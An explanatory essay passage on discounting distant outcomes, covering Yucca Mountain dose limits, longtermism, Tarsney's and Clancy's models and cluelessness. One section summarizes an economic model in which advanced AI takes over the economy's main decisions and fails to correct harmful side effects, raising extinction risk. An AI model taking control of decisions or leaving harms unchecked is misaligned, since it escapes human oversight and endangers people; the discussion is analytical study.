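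No one alive today will be able to check the million-year projection against events. Geologists can at least study the site's past. Volcanic activity nearby came in clusters about one million and four million years ago, and the nearest important fault moves about 0.02 millimeters a year, or 20 meters in a million years. There is no such record for the containers, and their failure largely determines when the peak comes and how high it is.

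### One late peak under different rules

Take the peak that Nevada described, with a median of 300 millirem and a mean of 900, and place it in year 400,000. A limit of 100 instead of 15 has the same effect as multiplying the dose by 0.15 and keeping the limit at 15. This makes it possible to compare all the rules on one scale:

| Rule | Weight in year 400,000 | Weighted dose (limit 15) | Result |
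|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 10,000 years | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Discount of 0.01% a year | 4 in 10^18 | 4 in 10^15 | Passes |
| Separate limit of 350, median | 0.043 | 13 | Passes |
| Separate limit of 100, mean | 0.15 | 135 | Fails |
| Limit of 15 throughout | 1 | 900 | Fails |

A discount of 0.01% a year removes only 1% of the weight after a century. By year 400,000, however, the peak dose would have to exceed 3 × 10^18 millirem to break the limit. That is far beyond any dose a person could survive, so the discount has the same practical effect as a cut-off.

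As in the sixty-year example, the result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 0.001% a year, the weight is 0.018 and the same peak counts as 16.5, so the repository narrowly fails. Radioactive decay follows a known exponential, but we can't use it to choose the discount rate, because the simulation already accounts for decay.

A separate limit avoids this sensitivity because it applies equally from year 10,000 to year one million. But the limit changes abruptly at year 10,000. A dose of 90 millirem breaks the rule in year 9,999 and meets it in year 10,001, so designers still benefit from delaying a leak. The later limit is also a matter of judgment, as the move from 350 to 100 millirem showed. But people can debate whether 100 millirem a year is acceptable, and compare it with doses they accept today, far more easily than they can debate a discount rate of 0.01% or 0.001%.

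With the Department's later estimate of 2 millirem, the repository passes under every rule in the table. The choice of rule would matter if new evidence about the containers raised the estimate back to 900 millirem, because the repository would then fail under the 2008 rule but could still be licensed under the 2001 rule.

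## Extinction risk and the value of the far future

The Yucca Mountain rules limit the yearly dose to one imaginary resident, so a late leak can do no more harm than an early one. Extinction is different because it would also prevent everything that could have come afterwards, and the longer civilization could last, the more there is to lose. The stakes may therefore grow as projections extend further into the future, even as confidence in those projections falls.

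Several writers have put both trends into one formula. Their conclusions range from ignoring nearly everything after 250 years to basing today's spending on the next million years. Most also treat effects that nobody can predict as zero, which is sometimes right but needs a separate argument in each case.

### Two formulas for confidence and stakes

Time × Scope, an informal proposal for AI systems, separates how much we care about an outcome from how sure we are that it will happen. It scores a plan as:

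U = Σ δ^t × ρ(t) × w_i × v_i(t)

Here δ^t is the ethical weight of year t, ρ(t) is a confidence factor such as e^(−kt), and w_i × v_i(t) is the weighted value of outcome i. Separating ethical weight from confidence answers part of Parfit's objection to discount rates that combine them, because a designer can set δ to 1 and give later people's welfare full ethical weight.

The proposed system also ignores outcomes beyond 250 years unless confidence in them is above 0.15. Confidence at year 250 is e^(−250k), so later outcomes count only if k is below 1.897/250, or about 0.76% a year. At lower rates, the cut-off moves to year 1.897/k, which is year 379 at 0.5% a year and year 1,897 at 0.1%. A radiation peak in year 400,000 would count only if k were below 0.0005% a year.

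Because of the exception, a small change in how fast confidence falls can change the result sharply. A harm of 1,000 units in year 300 counts as 151 units if confidence falls by 0.63% a year, but as zero if it falls by 0.64%.

The cut-off is meant to stop the system from pursuing very speculative events. If outcomes are about the same size every year, it has little effect, because at most 15% of the confidence weight lies beyond it. It matters when late outcomes are much larger than early ones, as they are when a danger arrives late. In practice the limit could be even stricter, because training simulations in the proposal are expected to run for only about 100 years.

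*When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. It multiplies forecasting skill at h years, e^(−kh), by the expected stakes at that distance, with no cut-off.

Suppose first that the stakes grow in proportion to h^b. With b = 1, for example, a safety rule might protect one more factory every year. The product h^b × e^(−kh) stops rising when the stakes' proportional growth, b/h, equals the rate of decay, k, so the peak is at h = b/k. If skill decays at 5% a year, the values are:

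| Years ahead | Stakes grow as h | Stakes grow as h² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 61 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 147 |
| 40 | 5.4 | 217 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 179 |

The peaks are at 20 and 40 years. A higher power of h delays the peak, but exponential decay always wins in the end.

If the stakes instead grow exponentially at rate g, the product is e^((g−k)h), which rises with distance only if g exceeds k. If stakes grow at 3% a year and skill decays at 2%, the product 100 years ahead is 2.72 times today's. If skill decays at 5%, it is 0.14 times today's.

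An analyst who thinks rates of 2% and 5% are equally likely should average the values calculated at each rate, as climate economists average discount factors. The average falls for 23 years, then rises to 1.43 in year 100. At the middle rate of 3.5%, the value would decline steadily to 0.61 over the same period.

The essay concludes that the importance of the far future is an empirical question that depends on k and how fast the stakes grow. Steady growth is a reasonable assumption for a few decades, but at 3% a year it would multiply the stakes by about ten trillion in 1,000 years. If growth slows to any power of time, a steady decay in forecasting skill will eventually outweigh it. The essay also warns that its formula assumes skill and stakes are unrelated, so it overstates the value of the largest stakes if they are the hardest to forecast.

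### Five links at 80%

The essay suggests measuring k by chaining forecasts together. Forecasters might first predict how many countries will adopt a safety standard by 2030, then how many laboratories will report their accidents by 2035. The fall in accuracy from one forecast to the next would give an estimate of the decay.

Ritwika Nandi, a friend of the essay's author, objected that probabilities multiply along a chain of projected events, such as one from a language model, so five links at 80% each leave only a 33% chance for the whole chain. The measured decay might then always look too fast to justify acting on any long-term goal.

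The author replied that multiplying the links' probabilities assumes the links are independent, while real ones often share causes. Suppose there is a 75% chance of stable government, and each link has a 95% chance of holding with it and a 35% chance without it. Each link still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 58%.

This reply works only if 80% is the chance of each link considered separately. If it is the chance of each link given that the earlier ones held, the product is 33% however strongly the links are correlated. Forecasters who think through a chain step by step usually estimate this conditional probability. Correlation can also lower the chance that the whole chain holds. For example, if countries adopt a standard mainly when it is too weak to change anything, success at one link makes success at the next less likely.

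Nandi's conclusion doesn't follow from 33% either, because the decay rate also depends on how many years the chain covers. With five years per link, an 80% chance at each link means a decay of 4.5% a year, which would outpace stakes growing at 3%. With ten years per link, the decay is 2.2% a year, and the stakes would grow faster. The essay recommends shorter chains and, where long ones are unavoidable, projects with the slowest decay. It also recommends keeping long-term commitments reversible until the forecasts behind them have proved accurate.

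### Discounting for the end of familiar trends

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses a confidence discount in a full cost-benefit analysis. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also enable small groups to engineer deadly viruses sooner. To see which effect matters more, Clancy compares the world as it is with one where science stops for a year.

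The analysis assumes that past trends may stop being a useful guide, for example because AI transforms the economy or civilization collapses. If p is the chance each year that they remain useful, total welfare is:

V = Σ [p^t × n(t)u(t) + (1 − p^t) × n̂(t)û(t)]

Here n and u are the number of people and their average welfare while the trends last, and n̂ and û are the same quantities afterwards.

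In Clancy's basic model, a pause in science changes neither the chance that the trends end nor welfare afterwards. The terms for welfare after the trends end, which Clancy does not assume to be zero, are therefore the same with and without the pause, and they cancel when Clancy subtracts one total from the other. Only the terms multiplied by p^t remain, which amounts to a confidence discount on the effect of the policy.

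Clancy sets p at 0.98, a discount of 2% a year. The discount combines a 1.6% chance of transformative AI, a 0.3% chance of another major economic break and a 0.08% chance of extinction from causes other than AI. Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would support a much lower rate, between 0.05% and 0.7%, but they cover only some of the ways trends could end.

In this model, discounting reduces the weight of the benefits more than that of the new danger, because the benefits come later. Clancy estimates that research takes 74 years to affect the average person's income and health: 20 years to become technology and 54 to spread around the world. The new danger would begin in about 15 years. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the danger starts with a weight of 0.74 and the benefits with a weight of 0.22. At 0.2%, the weights would be 0.97 and 0.86. Clancy chose the higher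 rate partly because it makes the case for science harder to prove.

Even after counting deaths from engineered pandemics, a dollar spent on scientific research still does far more good than a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. With the more realistic model of health, it does about 69 times as much good if those deaths are left out. Including them lowers this to 68 if the superforecasters' estimates are right, and to 48 if the experts' are.

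The result becomes much less certain when Clancy allows a virus to cause extinction. A year of science can then affect whether anybody reaches the period after familiar trends end, so that period no longer cancels. If V* is its total value and d is the yearly risk of extinction from such a virus, the expected loss from a year of science is:

loss = d × V* × (1 − p) / [1 − p(1 − d)]

If the risk is 0.023% a year, as the experts estimate, the final fraction is 0.99. Familiar trends would almost certainly end before a virus killed everyone, so nearly all of V* is at stake. The 2% discount had removed the later period from the calculation entirely, but here it reduces the value at stake by about 1%.

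Clancy measures V* in years of the world's present welfare. Under the experts' risk estimate, pausing science is better if V* exceeds 95 years. Under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.00016%, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

Suppose V* is worth 10,000 years. Clancy's break-even values then imply that a year of science brings a net benefit of 0.02 to 0.03 years of world welfare. The expected loss is 2.3 years on the experts' figures and 0.016 years on the superforecasters', so whether the benefit exceeds the loss depends on which group is right. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament's resolved questions do not settle the matter.

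### Events that cancel an effect

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives a different reason for the discount. Later events may wipe out the effect of what we do now, even if we predicted that effect correctly.

The example is a choice between two ways to spend $1 million. Given as cash to very poor people, the money buys about 3,000 years of healthy life. Spent on preventing extinction, for instance through research on new pathogens, it slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years. For the second option, Tarsney counts only the benefits that come after those 1,000 years.

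Those benefits continue until something makes the earlier rescue irrelevant. A war could destroy humanity in the year 9000, leaving the world as empty as if the rescue had failed. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that the grant still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the grant is:

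value = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Tarsney measures value in multiples of the cash transfers and chooses mostly cautious numbers:

- p is the increase in humanity's chance of survival. Tarsney assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for 1,000 years, could raise it by one percentage point. The grant buys 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of work available, so p is 2 × 10^−14.
- v_e is the value of a year of civilization on Earth, 2 million times that of the transfers.
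- v_s is the yearly value of settling one star with 300 million people, 100,000 times that of the transfers.
- n(t) is the number of settled stars. If people spread at a tenth of the speed of light, it grows with the cube of time until they have filled the Milky Way, and more slowly for a while after that.

While the cube law holds, dividing r by ten multiplies the value by 10,000, because the integral of t³ × e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. If humanity stays on Earth, the value is close to p × v_e/r, so dividing r by ten multiplies it by only ten.

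| Canceling events per year (r) | Value if people settle the stars | Value if people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 0.0004 |
| 0.00001 | 111,000 | 0.004 |
| 0.000001 | 158 million | 0.04 |

If people settle the stars, preventing extinction beats the cash transfers when r, the yearly rate of canceling events, is below 0.000182, or a 17% chance of such an event every 1,000 years. At that rate, the yearly value peaks after about 16,500 years (b/k = 3/0.000182). If people stay on Earth, r must be below 0.00000004, or one event in 25 million years. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible but far from certain and the second extremely demanding.

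*The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, as published in *Synthese*, compares the grant with a better charity, which buys 10,000 years of healthy life for the same money. This charity is more than three times as good as the earlier one, but the limit on r for the star-settling case falls only from 0.000182 to 0.000135, because the value depends on the fourth power of r.

Tarsney's discount avoids the main fault of a confidence discount. After a canceling event, the world is the same on average whether or not the grant succeeded, so zero is the right estimate of the remaining effect. The factor e^(−rt) is the probability that the effect still persists at time t, much as a damping factor can reflect the chance that a sales trend has not ended.

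Nobody knows r, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty favors the long term. Suppose that people will settle the stars, and that r has a 99.9% chance of being 0.001 and a 0.1% chance of being one in a million. At the average r, the grant is worth about a thousandth of the cash transfers. Averaging the grant's value across the two cases instead makes it worth 158,000 times the transfers, with nearly all of that value coming from the unlikely case. Weitzman's averaging has the same structure, but here a low r both makes the effect last longer and lets it reach the period when there is more to save.

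### Relying on tiny probabilities

Tarsney then assumes only a 0.1% chance that people will ever settle the stars. The grant is still worth 158 times as much as the cash transfers. But this advantage depends on a low r, on people settling the stars and on the grant preventing extinction. The chance of all three is 2 × 10^−20, or one in 50 billion billion.

Many people doubt that such a remote chance should outweigh a nearly certain benefit to the poor. Philosophers call an unlimited willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism. Tarsney proposes a rough test for it, in which the analyst ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and raises that probability until the leading option falls behind. Preventing extinction might lose its lead at a probability of about 10^−18 on pessimistic assumptions, and at 10^−8 or more on optimistic ones. Tarsney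 leaves open how much probability the analyst should ignore.

The problem comes partly from the deliberately low p. Tarsney cites another estimate, that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a p of at least 10^−7 for $1 million, five million times as high. With a p of 10^−10, which is still a tiny chance of success, and 100 times as much welfare on Earth as today, preventing extinction would be the better choice even without any settlement of space, as long as r stayed below 2% a year. Evidence for any particular p is very thin, so a decision that seems to depend on the discount rate may really depend on a guess about how much the money can reduce the risk.

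Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we maximize expected value, but that on some reasonable views it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Tarsney also suggests that concern for the future should perhaps extend over thousands or millions of years rather than billions. The discount still limits the horizon, but far less than a 2% rate would.

### A danger that grows over time

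Tarsney's r is constant. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a risk that mounts. In their model, advanced AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and growth rises to as much as 40% a year. In one scenario, growth has side effects that the AI fails to correct, such as pollution or easier access to weapons. The yearly risk of extinction, m(t), then rises with the logarithm of consumption C:

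m(t) = ε × ln C(t)

With consumption growing at 30% a year, the yearly extinction risk increases by 0.3ε every year. If ε is 0.001 and consumption starts at subsistence level, the yearly risk is 0.3% after ten years and 3% after a hundred. Humanity would last 72 years on average.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in exchange for the faster growth. The planner adds up welfare over time, weighting each year by the chance that humanity is still alive and by a discount for time preference. The table shows the risk the planner would accept when growth is 30% a year and welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption.

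| Discount rate | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable yearly rise in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years | 0.002 points |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years | 0.011 points |
| 3% | 45% | 42 years | 0.026 points |
| 5% | 34% | 30 years | 0.035 points |

A higher discount rate makes the planner more cautious about immediate extinction, because the wealth that would justify the gamble comes later and counts for less. When the danger comes late, a higher rate makes the planner accept more risk. As the rate rises from 0.2% to 5%, the largest acceptable increase in yearly risk grows 18-fold. Growiec and Prettner call the discount rate a double-edged sword because raising it gives less weight to both late danger and late benefits. In this table, the effect on the danger is stronger.

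The accepted risks are high because logarithmic welfare has no upper limit, so enough growth can make up for almost anything. Growiec and Prettner prefer a formula in which extra wealth adds less and less welfare, up to a limit. At a 3% discount rate, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction and rejects the AI if it brings any mounting risk of extinction. The discount rate therefore matters most to people who put a very high value on growth.

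They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up every year to avoid certain extinction in 100 years, again with logarithmic welfare and 30% growth. The answer is 92% at a discount rate of 3% and 27% at 5%. An analyst who started with 3% for time preference and added 2% for low confidence in the projection would get the same drop, even though the extinction is still certain and still 100 years away.

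Extinction risk can raise the discount rate. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, whereas they can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children. The paradox in the title is that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it.

Suppose the background risk of extinction is 1% a year, so that humanity can expect about 100 more years. Removing an extra one-off risk of 0.1% this year then saves 0.1 years on average. If the background risk were 0.1%, humanity could expect 1,000 years and the same action would save a full year. By this measure, a single act of prevention is worth less when the background risk is higher. A lasting reduction is worth much more, since cutting the background risk from 1% to 0.5% would add 100 years to humanity's expected future.

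### Counting an unpredictable effect as no effect

The two proposals multiply a predicted effect by confidence and add nothing for the remaining cases. Clancy's basic model assumes that science has no effect on welfare after familiar trends end. Tarsney leaves out any long-term effects of the cash transfers. All four assign zero value to effects that nobody can predict.

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) gives a practical reason for discounting the future. It allows that future lives may matter as much as present ones, but finds discounting hard to avoid because the number of possible worlds grows exponentially with time. This explains why analysts stop calculating, but it doesn't show that the worlds they leave out would be equally good whichever option they choose.

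A better defense is that unknown effects cancel on average. If someone takes the bus today instead of walking, this will change who meets whom, and eventually who is born. One of those people might start a war or cure a disease. But walking could also have led to either result, and nothing we know makes either more likely after the bus ride. If the chances of a gain and an equal loss are both 50%, the expected effect is zero, so the passenger can reasonably ignore these unknown effects.

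The reply is that we can't assume this symmetry for many important choices, because we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no evidence that they balance exactly. We also know too little to replace the assumption with an estimate of the net effect. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. For example, faster science might lead to an engineered plague, or to the vaccine that stops one. It might make governments richer and more stable, or give dictators better means of surveillance.

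Even a slight imbalance between the chances of good and bad long-run effects could cancel the estimated benefit of faster science. Suppose the later future is worth 10,000 years of present world welfare, and a year of faster science will make it either 1% better or 1% worse, a difference of 100 years each way. If the chance of the bad result is 50.01% and the chance of the good one is 49.99%, the expected loss is 0.02 years, about as large as the whole net benefit of a year of science in Clancy's model with the experts' risk estimates. Nobody can estimate such a probability to a hundredth of a percentage point, yet the assumption of zero effect implies that it is exactly 50%.

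Some philosophers would therefore give a range instead of a single probability. If the chance of the bad result is between 49% and 51%, the expected effect is between a gain of 2 years and a loss of 2 years, and the known benefit of 0.02 years is too small to settle the question. A range reflects the evidence better, but it doesn't tell the decision maker which option is better. Tarsney assumes precise probabilities throughout, and suspects that the case for longtermism may be harder to make without them.

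Cluelessness is just as much a problem for people who focus on the near term. In Tarsney's model, if people settle the stars and r is 0.00001, a grant to prevent extinction is worth 111,000 times as much as the cash transfers. If the transfers lowered humanity's chance of survival by just 1/111,000 as much as that grant raises it, the long-term loss would equal their entire benefit. Tarsney replies that if charities for the poor had the larger long-term effects, this would change which projects longtermists should support without refuting longtermism.

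Tarsney also describes a case in which an effect lasts but has no expected value. Saving humanity may ensure that a civilization exists in a million years, but not that it is a good one. If civilizations drift unpredictably between happiness and misery, the average value of their survival could be close to zero. Here too, anyone who assumes the value is zero is making a claim about how civilizations behave, and would have to argue for it.

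*When Decay Meets Stakes* argues that cluelessness is less of a worry once we treat ignorance as something to measure and reduce. Scored forecasts over five or ten years can show which kinds of reasoning fail, and review clauses let later generations correct mistakes. But no forecast that resolves in ten years will show whether faster science makes the next thousand years slightly better or worse. Scored forecasts are most useful for choices that we can postpone or reverse, and extinction would leave no chance to do either.

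Even if an analyst has good reason to count a policy's effect on the chance of extinction as zero, that chance stays at its base rate.
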